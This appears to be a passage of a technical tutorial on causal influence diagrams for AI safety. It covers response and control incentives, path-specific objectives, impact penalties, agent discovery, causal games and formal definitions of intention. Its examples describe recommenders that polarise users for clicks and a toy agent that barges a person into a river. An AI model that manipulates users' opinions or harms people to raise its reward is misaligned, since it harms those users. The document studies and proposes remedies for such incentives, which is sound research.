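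There is a graphical criterion here too. First delete the information link from any observation that can't help the agent, meaning one that is d-separated from the utilities downstream of D given D and the other observations. The graph admits a response incentive on X if and only if a directed path from X to D remains. (The same trimmed graph serves for value of control, which requires a directed path from X to a utility node.)

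Everitt and colleagues prove that such a path is enough by building a model that forces the agent to use the path, and verifying this with the nested counterfactual U_{D_{X=0}}. In the simplest case, S is a hidden fair coin with values −1 and 1. X equals 1 unless somebody intervenes. The agent observes W = X·S, chooses D from −1, 0 and 1, and receives U = S·D.

1. Without an intervention, W = S. The agent can choose D = W, which gives S² = 1 every time, the highest possible utility.
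2. In the inner run, set X to 0. Now W = 0 whatever S is, so the decision is independent of S under any policy.
3. In the outer run, X and S have their usual values, and D is held at the recorded decision. The expected utility is 𝔼[S] × 𝔼[D_{X=0}] = 0.
4. An optimal policy gets 1, so its decision in the inner run must differ from its usual decision in at least one setting. Every optimal policy therefore responds to X.

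In larger graphs, the observation may be connected to the utility only through colliders. The proof then uses a chain of hidden coins S^0, …, S^m, and the agent has to match the last one. The agent observes S^0 and the product of each neighbouring pair, and can multiply all of these to get S^m.

The proof uses U_{D_{X=0}} rather than U_{X=0} because X might also affect the coin, and setting X to 0 throughout could then change the target as well as the decision.

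A response incentive can be good or bad. Designers want a system to respond to its shutdown button. In the university's grade predictor, the graph admits an unwelcome response incentive on race, through the applicant's high school, which helps to predict grades. Everitt and colleagues prove that a sensitive attribute has a response incentive exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to it. Withholding the high school from the predictor removes the path from race to the prediction. The predictor also has an information link from gender, but gender gives no information about grades, so an optimal predictor can ignore it.

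### Training without the incentive

A designer who finds an unwanted control incentive can try to remove it through training. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this for "delicate state", the parts of the environment that are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate manipulation. Political beliefs may be an example, since few people would trust a company to specify which beliefs its users should have.

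Their path-specific objective counts only the effect of an action on utility that doesn't pass through the delicate variable. With one decision and a delicate variable X, this amounts to choosing π to maximise

𝔼_π[U_{X_π̄}],

where π̄ is a baseline policy. Since π̄ supplies the value of X, the agent can't improve this objective by changing X, so in the diagram for what the agent is now optimising, no directed path runs from D to X. The baseline value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the path would come back.

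In the running example, let π̄ be π0, which never posts polarising content. Every user then has O = 0 for the purpose of scoring, and U = D + 3·O·T + D·O reduces to U = D. The agent has no incentive on opinions, but it still gets a click for each polarising post, so it still posts them to everyone. With the fee of two clicks, the score becomes D − 2D = −D, and the agent stops:

| Objective | Best policy | Users polarised | Actual utility |
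|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Always polarising | 40% | 2.6 |
| Clicks, opinions held at π0 values | Always polarising | 40% | 2.6 |
| Clicks minus fee | Polarising only for susceptible users | 40% | 1.2 |
| Clicks minus fee, opinions held at π0 values | Never polarising | 0% | 0 |

Removing the incentive changed the behaviour in the last pair because the polarising post was worth its fee only for its effect on opinions. The behaviour stayed the same in the first pair because the direct click was enough to justify the post.

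The baseline also matters. If we keep the fee but hold opinions at their π1 values, a susceptible user counts as polarised whatever the system posts. Both posts then score 3, so the agent might choose either.

**The ice cream experiment.** Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method on a small problem in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can get past only by barging the person into a river. The person's position is the delicate variable, and the objective holds it at its current value. To judge the results, the researchers also computed a return with a penalty of 11 for barging, which the agents never saw:

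| Agent | Behaviour | Average return | Return with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Takes the short path only if the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The last agent sometimes barges by accident and then uses the short path, because scoring now takes the person's position in the river as given. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable, though it means the agent benefits from its own accidents. The results follow almost directly from the payoffs, so they illustrate the method more than they test it.

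**The recommender experiment.** The second experiment used a simulation by Krueger and co-authors with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Neural networks recommended articles and received a reward for each click. Users who clicked visited more often, and all users became more interested in whatever they saw. The networks learned from clicks, and every 10 steps the best of them replaced the worst. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate but not loyalty, on the view that a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. They changed the score that decided which networks to copy, so that it held preferences at one of three baselines:

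- the users' initial preferences;
- the preferences that would have developed under random recommendations;
- a simple forecast in which each user's favourite type becomes slightly more favoured at every step.

Across 100 random seeds of 2,000 steps each, all three versions reduced preference drift compared with ordinary training. The random-recommendation baseline did slightly better than the others. Accuracy stayed similar, loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, and training took less than 15% longer. An alternative from Krueger and co-authors, which moves the networks between groups of users, reduced drift at first but eventually increased it because it made the networks more accurate.

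Preferences still drifted under every method. Even random recommendations caused some drift, since users always came to like what they saw. Accurate recommendations caused more because they repeatedly showed each user the same topics. The running example has the same problem on a smaller scale. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their method is safe only if the delicate variable is stable, meaning unlikely to be harmed as a side effect. They know of no general way to prove stability, and the users' preferences in this simulation are unstable by construction.

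The objective can also be hard to compute. When an agent acts over several steps, other parts of the environment can be recanting witnesses, in which case experiments can't determine the path-specific effect. Designers can compute it in a simulator or approximate it with extra assumptions. Even an inaccurate approximation can remove the incentive, as long as the values it uses for the delicate variable don't depend on the agent's actions.

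### Side effects

Instrumental control incentives exclude side effects by design. An agent has no such incentive on a variable that doesn't influence its utility, even if every optimal policy changes that variable. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that this definition is too narrow for people's preferences, and defines a broader incentive to influence preferences that also covers influence arising as a side effect of optimisation.

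Carey defines a separate impact incentive to distinguish the two ideas. An impact incentive on X exists if, in some setting, every optimal policy moves X by more than a chosen distance from its value under a baseline policy. The recommender trained with opinions held at their π0 values has an impact incentive on opinions relative to π0, since every optimal policy polarises the susceptible users. A graph admits an impact incentive on X if D has a directed path to X and a directed path to some utility node, even if neither path continues into the other.

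Designers can reduce impact by penalising the system for moving X away from its baseline. In the running example without the fee, suppose the system loses 6 clicks for each user whose opinion differs from what π0 would have produced. A polarising post to a susceptible user is now worth 5 − 6 = −1, so the system sends neutral posts to susceptible users and polarising posts to the rest. Nobody becomes polarised, and the system gets 0.6 clicks per user.

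This system has an instrumental control incentive on opinions. If a susceptible user held the opinion a polarising post would have produced, the system would score 3 − 6 = −3 instead of 0. The penalty made opinions affect the score, and the result here is better than when they didn't. So the presence or absence of an incentive on a sensitive variable doesn't reliably show whether a system's behaviour is harmful.

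The better remedy depends on what designers want for the variable. Carey recommends a path-specific objective if designers are worried about manipulation but accept other changes, such as users discovering new interests. An impact penalty is more appropriate if they want to keep the variable near a known baseline, whatever causes it to change. For instance, they might want a recommender to resist political content creators trying to radicalise its users.

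An impact penalty can also require a cross-world comparison for each user. Carey suggests avoiding this by comparing the distributions of X under the two policies, which experiments can measure. But a system could then polarise some users and moderate an equal number of others without penalty.

### Objections and replies

**The graph doesn't show how strong an incentive is.** A system that gains a thousandth of a click by changing opinions can have the same graph as one that gains four clicks. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that it also lets a designer draw conclusions without knowing any of the quantities. If the functions are known, comparing the two sides of the definition gives a size, such as 4 clicks for a susceptible user under π1. That figure applies to only one choice of d, though, and doesn't predict how far the system would go to keep those clicks.

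**The graph has to be correct.** Designers can't be sure that the arrow from opinions to clicks belongs in the graph, and leaving it out would hide the incentive completely. Carey adds that with abundant experimental data, we might measure properties such as fairness directly, without graphical criteria. This won't always work for control incentives, as the steady and flipping models show.

**Whether the criterion admits an incentive can depend on which part of a system we model as the agent.** Carey credits an example to Paul Christiano. A Q-learner estimates how much reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. If we model the whole system as an agent that maximises reward, the criterion admits an incentive on the next state, because the action affects the next state, which affects the reward. If we model only the part that picks the action as the agent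 and make the estimate its utility, the criterion no longer admits that incentive, because the estimate depends on the current state and the action, with no path through the next state. Both diagrams describe the same physical system, so any harm it does to the next state is the same in both. Carey says that more research is needed on how to choose between such models. Until then, a designer should be wary of a diagram whose utility is an estimate of something further downstream.

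**Trained systems aren't optimal.** The definition is also sensitive to exact ties. Suppose a neutral post got exactly 5 clicks from every susceptible user, whatever their opinion. Both posts would then be optimal for these users, so an optimal policy could send them all neutral posts regardless of their opinions, and there would be no incentive. If the neutral post got 4.99 clicks instead, only the polarising post would be optimal and the incentive would return. No realistic training process could reliably distinguish these two cases.

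Carey and colleagues grant that incentive analysis predicts behaviour only imperfectly. It supports a stronger claim when it rules an incentive out, because the first half of the proof of the graphical criterion applies to every policy, including bad ones. If no directed path runs from the decision through opinions to utility, then no recommender, however poorly trained, gets any of that utility by changing opinions. This covers only the utility in the diagram, so a system that has learned to pursue something other than its training reward needs a separate diagram.

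## Interventions the agent can anticipate, and models with several decisions

Every query so far has fixed the policy first and then changed a variable, so the agent's policy doesn't adapt to the change. That suits questions about where a system's score came from. But if a designer plans a permanent change, the system will probably adapt to it, and the designer needs to know what will happen once it does.

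### Fixed and re-chosen policies

The original recommender example doesn't show the difference. If we hold everyone's opinion at moderate, a polarising post still gets one click, so π1 stays optimal and earns 1 click per user whether or not the system knows about the change.

With the earlier fee of two clicks for each polarising post, the score becomes

U = D + 3·O·T + D·O − 2D = 3·O·T + D·O − D.

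The optimal policy with the fee, π*, posts polarising content only to susceptible users and earns 1.2.

If we hold O at 0, the score reduces to −D. An agent that doesn't know this keeps following π* and loses a click on each of the 40% of users who are susceptible:

𝔼_π*[U_{O=0}] = 0.4 × (−1) = −0.4.

An agent that does know chooses its policy again and stops posting polarising content:

max_π 𝔼_π[U_{O=0}] = 0.

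With one decision, re-choosing the policy can never lower the score, because the old policy is still available. Holding the policy fixed is the right way to measure how much π* gains from polarised opinions, which is 1.2 − (−0.4) = 1.6. But if users became impossible to polarise, a well-trained recommender would choose a new policy and lose only 1.2. Value of control already accounts for re-choosing, because it maximises over policies.

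A system can learn to adapt to a change through training, without being told about it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) explains when this is possible, using a task that an agent repeats many times. The agent can learn to adapt to a change that applies in every trial, but not to one that applies only in a single trial after learning has finished. Whether the agent can adapt depends on its information rather than on when the change is made, so even an early change leaves its policy fixed if the agent never detects it.

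### Mechanised diagrams

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* represents both kinds of question in one graph. Its causal games are causal influence diagrams with any number of agents, each with its own decisions and utilities. To "mechanise" a diagram, we give every node an extra parent that specifies how the node works. For a decision D, this parent is Π_D, whose value is the decision rule, and for any other node V, it is Θ_V, whose value is V's function or probabilities.

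Arrows between these new nodes show what an agent takes into account when it chooses a policy. In the recommender, Θ_O and Θ_U both have arrows into Π_D, because the best policy depends on how posts change opinions and on what earns clicks. If we assume only that the policy is a best response, Θ_T also has an arrow into Π_D. If there were no susceptible users, the agent would never have to choose a post for them, so any choice would count as a best response.

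The modeller must also specify a rationality relation, which lists the rules an agent might choose given everything else. The usual relation is that the agent maximises expected utility, but another option is that it comes within some margin of the maximum.

An intervention on O does not change Π_D, and the result is −0.4. The paper calls this a post-policy intervention, and we compute its effect by solving the game first and then changing it. An intervention on Θ_O replaces O = T·D with O = 0 before the agent chooses, and the result is 0. This is a pre-policy intervention, so we change the game before solving it.

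### Why an answer can be a set

With several agents, there may be more than one rational outcome. In the paper's main example, a worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and decides whether to go to university. A firm sees only whether the worker went, then decides whether to hire them. A job adds 5 to the worker's utility, and university subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard one.

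In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. This game has three kinds:

| Who goes to university | Whom the firm hires | Worker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | All non-graduates, and graduates with any probability q | 5 |
| Half of the hard workers | All graduates, and non-graduates with probability 4/5 | 4 |
| Everyone | All graduates, and non-graduates with probability at most 3/5 | 3.5 |

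Suppose the state forces every worker to get a degree. If the firm knows this, it learns nothing from a degree, so it hires everyone and the worker's expected payoff is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. If the firm doesn't know, it keeps its old rule. If some workers were already getting degrees, that rule is to hire all graduates, so the expected payoff is still 3.5. But if nobody was, the firm never had to apply its rule for graduates, so the probability q of hiring one could be anything, and the worker's expected payoff is 5q − 1.5.

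The paper gives this answer as the set {−1.5, 3.5}, the values for q = 0 and q = 1. But its description of the equilibria implies that every value in between is also possible. One can still ask whether a claim is true in every equilibrium, or report the lowest and highest values.

Sets can also arise with a single agent. If we announce that every user's opinion will be polarised, the score with the fee becomes 3T for either post. Every policy then earns 1.2, but the share of users who get polarising posts could be anything from 0 to 100%. The set can also be empty, because some games have no equilibrium when agents randomise separately at each decision.

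The problem of the private coin arises again with counterfactuals. The paper's convention gives each decision rule an independent random draw in every decision context. The earlier recommender, for example, tosses a fair coin and ignores T. Suppose a susceptible user got the polarising post, and we ask how often this user, still susceptible, would have clicked on the post the system would have chosen had T been 0. The convention redraws the post, so the expected number of clicks is 2.5, whereas holding the coin fixed gives 5. The convention also identifies a rule by its action probabilities, so two policies that each post polarising content half the time count as one rule and share their draws, and the nested counterfactual is 1.3. If one of them posts it 50.1% of the time, the draws are independent and the value drops to about 1.2. The paper offers the convention for cases where nothing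 is known about how the agent randomises, and notes that other constructions are possible.

These interventions are visible either to every agent or to none. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, let each agent see a different subset of the interventions. For example, the state might tell workers but not firms about a new entry rule. They prove that four operations are enough to build any intervention on a causal game: replacing how an ordinary variable works, replacing a mechanism, adding a variable and removing one.

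### Finding the decisions by experiment

So far the modeller has declared which nodes are decisions. Kenton and colleagues propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that fits a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it fails this test because it wouldn't change if somebody widened the pipe.

The smallest example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. With probability 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If experimenters change the 0.9 to 0.1, that probability falls to 0.3, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left.

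To apply the test in general, we hold every mechanism but two fixed, vary the mechanism of one variable W, and see whether the mechanism of another variable V responds. If it does, two further checks show whether V is a decision and W its utility:

- V's mechanism should still respond to W's when W can't affect anything downstream. Otherwise W is only a means to something else.
- V's mechanism should stop responding when V can't affect anything downstream. Otherwise V isn't adapting for the sake of its consequences.

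The mouse also responds to changes in how slippery the ice is, but only if its position affects whether it gets the cheese. Position is therefore a chance node. Getting the cheese passes both checks, so it is the utility.

An agent may care about a variable even if one intervention on it leaves the agent's optimal policy unchanged. In the recommender without the fee, π1 stays optimal when opinions are held at moderate, so the system appears not to care about opinions. But if we reversed the effect of posts, so that neutral posts polarised susceptible users and polarising posts left them moderate, neutral posts would get 3 clicks from these users and polarising posts only 1. An optimal recommender would then switch to showing them neutral posts.

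Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. These require, among other things, that agents respond optimally to every change and break ties in a fixed order. Experimenters must also be able to set any variable to any deterministic function of its parents, which is plausible in a simulator but hardly so when the variables are people's opinions.

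By this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent on its own, because it doesn't adapt if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently for such a heater. Similarly, a policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen usually isn't an agent, but the training process is. This fits the incentive analysis in the previous section, which is about what optimisation would favour.

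### What adaptation reveals about incentive diagrams

Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks, so that changing a user's opinion would no longer affect its score. Kenton and colleagues object that the diagram doesn't show where the predictor came from. Suppose designers fitted it to the clicks of users whose opinions earlier posts had already changed. If posts influenced opinions differently, the predictor would be different, and so would the recommender's policy. The recommender would therefore be adapting to how its posts influence people, even though the ordinary diagram has no path from its post through opinions to its score.

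The graphical theorem still holds here. For any one predictor, holding opinions fixed leaves the score unchanged under every policy. But if a company refits its predictor every week, the system responds to its own influence over users, and a diagram of a single week would not show this. Kenton and colleagues conclude that we can trust graphical incentive analysis only when no mechanism other than a decision rule depends on another mechanism.

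They also return to Paul Christiano's worry that whether a system has an incentive depends on which part we call the agent. In their version, a "critic" estimates the reward for each action and an "actor" follows its advice. Modelling only the critic as an agent suggests that the system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward. The experimental procedure finds two agents, so the single-agent criterion doesn't apply. If we merge them into one agent, the criterion shows an incentive to influence both variables. This rules out the misleading critic-only diagram, but there is still no incentive concept for several agents.

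The procedure has limitations too. It classifies a human and a robot as one agent if they share a utility. Its labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out the cheese, for example, the procedure labels the mouse's position as the mouse's utility.

### When a later decision observes X

A model with several decisions needs a rule for each, and a complete set of rules is called a policy profile. Given a profile, every node has a function, so composition and causal irrelevance still hold. But the single-decision reductions compared policies that differed at only one node.

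Suppose that after the post, a second part of the recommender sees the user's opinion O and decides whether to show an advert (A = 1) or not (A = 0). It sees neither T nor the post. An advert earns 2 from a susceptible user and loses 1 on anyone else, and for simplicity nothing else counts:

U = A·(3T − 1).

The opinion is still O = T·D. The only directed path from the post to the score is D → O → A → U, so O fully mediates the effect of D on U.

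Under π0 all opinions are moderate and reveal nothing about the user. Showing everyone an advert earns 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, which is better than showing none. Under π1 the polarised users are exactly the susceptible ones, so the best rule is to show adverts only to them, which earns 0.8.

If we give π0's users the opinions that π1 would have produced, the full-mediation reduction predicts π1's score, 0.8. But the outer run still uses the advert rule that suited π0:

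| Posts | Opinions | Advert rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | from π0 | everyone | 0.2 |
| π1 | from π1 | polarised users only | 0.8 |
| π0 | from π1 | everyone | 0.2 |
| π0 | from π1 | polarised users only | 0.8 |

Fixing the later rule restores the reduction. Once the advert rule ρ is the same in every run, A is an ordinary chance node and

𝔼_{π,ρ}[U_{O_π′}] = 𝔼_{π′,ρ}[U].

Both sides are 0.2 if ρ shows adverts to everyone, and 0.8 if it shows them only to polarised users. The reduction for holding the decision, 𝔼_π[U_{D_π′}] = 𝔼_π′[U], fails in the same way and needs the same correction. Using the same policy in both runs is still harmless, provided it is the same at every decision.

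When we apply the rule about a variable with no directed path to the utility, information links into later decisions count as part of a path. Here the opinion affects the score only because the advert system reads it. If we ignored that link, we would wrongly conclude that holding opinions fixed changes nothing. Under π1 with adverts only for polarised users, holding every opinion at moderate lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.

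Re-choosing the advert rule also works in this example. If the advert system learns that opinions now come from π1, it switches to showing adverts only to polarised users and earns 0.8. When O is held fixed, the score depends on the advert rule in the same way under π0 and π1, so the best achievable score is also the same.

The trouble arises because the best advert rule depends on the posting policy. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch call this strategic relevance, and *Reasoning about Causality in Games* gives their graphical test for it. We add a parent to D to represent its policy, then check whether this parent is d-connected to the later decision's utility, given the later decision and what that decision observes. The parent is d-connected here because O is a collider between D and T, and the advert system observes O. If the system also saw T, that path would be blocked. The best rule would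 then be to show adverts to susceptible users whatever the posting policy, and both sides of the reduction would equal 0.8.

### Composing models

A closely related condition determines when we can solve a later decision separately. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends structural causal influence models so that decisions can have constraints, such as a budget, and some variables without parents can lack a function or distribution until another model supplies their values. Two models join at these open variables, which form the "bridge" between them.

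In the simplest example, a consumer decides how much to spend this year and how much next year. This year affects next year only through savings. If high spending this year also makes next year's spending less satisfying, a model of next year must include this year's spending as well as savings.

Benthall and Lujan call a split orthomodular if the later model's decisions and observations d-separate the bridge from the later model's utilities. The best later rules then don't depend on the earlier ones, so we can find the later model's highest expected utility for each value of the bridge and use these numbers as payoffs when solving the earlier model. If each model has 1,000 possible policies and the bridge has 10 values, their formula gives 11,000 cases to check in the worst case, instead of a million.

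The advert example shows what goes wrong without the condition. The bridge consists of T and O, and T affects the score directly, but the advert system doesn't observe T. Solving the later model separately for each bridge value gives 2 for susceptible users and 0 for the rest, or 0.8 on average, even under π0. This is higher than the true maximum under π0, which is 0.2, because the calculation lets the advert system use information it doesn't have.

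When a query fixes the policies, we can replace each maximum with the expected utility under the given later rule. Showing adverts to everyone gives 2 for susceptible users and −1 for the others, which averages to the correct 0.2. This calculation doesn't require the split to be orthomodular, because the later rule is already fixed.

To model an agent over many periods, Benthall and Lujan repeat one model, feed its final values into the next period's open variables, and add a discount factor that can vary. They call the result a structural causal decision process. It treats memory as a variable like any other, so memory can be limited or costly. In one example, an agent pays to reduce the random drift in what it remembers about its income. Analyses of the usual model of an agent with partial information, the partially observable Markov decision process, typically assume that the agent keeps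 a full summary of its past observations. The claim that structural causal decision processes are more general depends on that assumption. These processes also cover only one agent so far, so they can't yet represent the firm and the worker.

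## Using nested counterfactuals to define intention

In the running example, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the opinions of susceptible users, since its score depends on how its posts affect them. But we can't infer from this why it chooses those posts. It might post polarising content to change opinions, or to get direct clicks, with the change in opinions as a useful side effect.

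*The Reasons that Agents Act*, by Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors, offers a way to tell these apart. On this account, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another policy would make that policy just as good as the one the agent chose. Someone who waters plants to make them grow would have no reason to water them if they were going to grow anyway.

### The comparison

Let π be the policy the agent follows and π̂ an alternative. For a single variable X, the test is whether

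𝔼_π[U] ≤ 𝔼_π̂[U_{X_π}].

The left side is what the agent's own policy earns. On the right, the inner run uses π to find the value of X, and the outer run uses π̂ with X held at that value. (The test for a control incentive keeps the agent's own policy in the outer run and takes X from a different decision.)

Let X be the user's opinion O, and let π̂ be π0, which never posts polarising content:

| Score | Policy followed | What it earns | What π0 earns with those opinions guaranteed |
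|---|---|---|---|
| 3·O·T | π1: always polarising | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Original clicks, D + 3·O·T + D·O | π1: always polarising | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Original clicks minus a fee of 2 per polarising post | Polarising only for susceptible users | 1.2 | 1.2 |

In the first row, a system whose users were going to become polarised anyway could stop posting polarising content and lose nothing, so it intends the change in opinions. The same is true with the fee, because the direct click doesn't cover the fee. With the original clicks, the system would still do better by posting, so the change in opinions isn't a sufficient reason for its policy. It could still be one of several reasons, which the full definition allows for.

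### Three cases behind the full definition

Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, leaving the garage alone would be at least as good for him, so he intends to collect the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still burn down the garage for the money, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would do so. The definition matches what lawyers call direct intent. It leaves out near-certain side effects, which the law sometimes counts as indirectly intended.

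Alice donates to a charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter. Using invented numbers, suppose each of the three benefits is worth 2 to her and the donation costs 3. Donating gives her 6 − 3 = 3. If she kept her money and got one of the benefits anyway, she would have only 2, so no benefit passes the comparison alone. If she got any two, she would have 4, so any two pass together.

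Ward and co-authors therefore let an agent intend an outcome as part of a set. Each of Alice's benefits belongs to a pair that passes. Any of these pairs would still pass with the newsletter added, so they also require that no smaller set passes. This excludes the newsletter and also keeps Alice's car out of a set with Bob's insurance money.

A spy signals the location of a minefield to enemy submarines, hoping to lead them into it. The minefield is sometimes to the east and sometimes to the west. In some settings the signal never arrives and a submarine picks a direction at random. If it picks the direction of the minefield, the spy gets the outcome they wanted but did not intentionally cause it, because the submarine would have gone there whatever the spy did.

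To handle luck, the definition uses contextual interventions, which fix a variable in some settings and let its usual function determine it in the others. For a set of settings w, X takes the value X_π(ε) if ε is in w, and otherwise the value given by its usual function. Guaranteeing the submarine's direction in settings where the signal never arrives makes no difference to any policy, so a minimal w excludes those settings.

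### The exact definition

An agent with policy π intentionally causes the value of X in setting ε if we can find an alternative policy π̂ from a chosen reference set, a set S of variables that includes X, and a set of settings w_Z for each variable Z in S, with ε in w_X, such that:

1. 𝔼_π[U] ≤ 𝔼_π̂[U_{S_π|w}], where the subscript means that we hold each Z in S at Z_π(ε) in the settings in w_Z, and nowhere else;
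2. the inequality fails for any smaller choice of variables or settings.

As before, U is the total utility. The model represents the world as the agent believes it to be, so a recommender whose model has no arrow from posts to opinions can't intend to polarise anyone, even if it gets many clicks by doing so.

If clicks equal 3·O·T, S = {O} passes the test when we guarantee opinions only for susceptible users. Other users stay moderate under π0 anyway, so the guarantee doesn't need to cover their settings. The system therefore intentionally polarises susceptible users but doesn't intentionally keep the others moderate.

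With the original clicks, {O} falls short by 1.4, and adding other variables to the set doesn't make O part of the intention. The definition lets S contain any variable in the model except the random inputs, including decision and utility nodes. Adding T doesn't help, because T is the same under every policy. Holding D or U at its π1 values is enough without O, so O is redundant in any set that includes either. Using either of the other two policies as the alternative doesn't help. By the exact definition, the system intends its posts and its clicks but not the change in opinions, even though that change brings in 1.6 of its 2.6 clicks.

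This verdict depends on how we draw the utility. Suppose we divide the same clicks between two utility nodes, as we did with Vassend's rule: U^D = D + D·O and U^T = 3·O·T. Now consider what π0 earns with various things guaranteed at their π1 values:

| Guaranteed | U^D | U^T | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| U^D | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| O and U^D | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

The set {O, U^D} reaches 2.6 and both members are needed, so the system now intends to polarise susceptible users, even though the users, the posts and the total score are unchanged. If we barred utility nodes from S, dividing the clicks would make no difference, and the system would not intend to polarise those users in either diagram.

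### The earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner

The use of sets comes from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). In one of its cases, Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. He gains 50 from each death and loses 200 if he goes to jail. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. He would not plant it if both were certain to die anyway, so he intends both deaths, even though neither meets the definition when tested alone.

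The recommender with the original clicks is in the same position as Louis. Either the direct clicks or the effect on opinions would be reason enough to post polarising content. If Louis intends both deaths, it seems right that the system intends to polarise its users. The model with two utility nodes gives this result. The model with a single node gets it wrong because we can't guarantee the direct clicks separately.

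Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner met a similar problem. In their example, studying has a utility of -1 for a student, but it leads to good grades with a utility of 10, which lead to a job that also has a utility of 10. Guaranteeing the grades would also guarantee the job, so the grades alone are enough to explain the studying, and under their definition the student doesn't intend to get the job. They fixed this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment from good grades, so that the student intends both the grades and the job. Under the newer definition, separate utility nodes for the grades and the job would also fix the problem.

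They conclude that what an agent intends depends on how it is modelled. In their version of the trolley problem, an agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it before it kills five people. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the agent intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, the agent intends his death. Somebody could therefore clear a system of a bad intention by redrawing the diagram. Giving a separate utility node to each thing the system values separately, and saying so, would at least make the modelling choice visible.

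Both definitions compare the agent's policy with a chosen set of alternatives, called the reference set, but they use the set differently. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare the policy with the best alternative in the set. For example, Daniel funds a programme with 5 schools and 4 clinics instead of one with 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and either programme has an overhead of 1, so his choice is worth 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. If 5 schools were guaranteed, the other programme would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, so by this comparison he intends only the schools. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this odd result by comparing his choice only with doing nothing. Doing nothing would be better than his choice only if both the schools and the clinics were guaranteed, so he intends both.

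The newer definition requires only that some alternative in the set work. If doing nothing is in the set, Daniel intends both, whatever the other alternatives are. This also helps with ties. When clicks are 3·O·T, a policy that posts polarising content only to susceptible users already earns 1.2. Compared with that policy, π1 needs no guarantee, so we would find no intention if we tested only against the best alternative, but we still find one if we can use π0.

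Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first define what it means to intend to affect a variable. They then say that an agent intends to bring about a particular value if it intends to affect the variable, the value is possible, and no other possible value gives higher expected utility. Ward and co-authors object to the last step. In their example, a recommender shows addictive videos to keep people watching, and now and then a user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the system its highest possible reward. The older definition implies that the system intends users to fall asleep, which it can't influence, and doesn't intend them to watch while awake, even though that is why it chose addictive videos. The newer definition avoids both mistakes in this example because it is applied to outcomes in particular settings, and it excludes settings where the user would have fallen asleep whatever the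 system showed.

### Intention and actual causation

A decision is an actual cause of an outcome, in Halpern's sense, if both occurred and a different decision would have changed the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values. Holding variables fixed matters when a backup would have produced the same outcome. Suppose Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock, but Billy would have shattered it with his if she hadn't thrown. If we hold fixed that Billy didn't throw, the bottle wouldn't have shattered without Suzy's throw, so her throw is an actual cause.

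Ward and co-authors prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model of the world. They reason that if π̂ led to the same outcome in some setting, guaranteeing the outcome there would make no difference, so the setting couldn't belong to a minimal set. They infer that an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that would happen under every policy.

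That inference fails when there are backups. Suppose Suzy gains 2 if the bottle shatters and loses 1 if Billy throws. Throwing gives her 2, and not throwing gives her 2 − 1 = 1. Now suppose she doesn't throw, and consider what we could guarantee:

- If the bottle is sure to shatter, Billy still throws and she gets 1.
- If Billy is sure not to throw, the bottle stays whole and she gets 0.
- If both are guaranteed, she gets 2, as much as by throwing.

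The pair is minimal, so by the definition Suzy intentionally shatters the bottle, even though it would shatter whatever she did. The proof ignores the other variables in the set, but the theorem is still true, because we can hold those variables at their actual values, as the definition of actual causation allows. The verdict on Suzy also seems reasonable, because she does throw the rock to break the bottle without Billy's help. But under this definition, an agent can intend an outcome that it couldn't have prevented.

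### The same graph as for control incentives

An agent can intentionally cause a value of X only if there is a directed path from its decision through X to a utility node. Without such a path, the score is the same whether or not X is guaranteed, so no minimal set contains X. Any graph with such a path has some model in which the agent intends an outcome of X.

This is the same criterion as for an instrumental control incentive, and Ward and co-authors take the match as evidence that their definition captures instrumental goals. The two properties can still differ in a given model. With the original clicks and one utility node, the recommender has a control incentive on the opinions of susceptible users but doesn't intend to change them.

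### Inferring intention from behaviour

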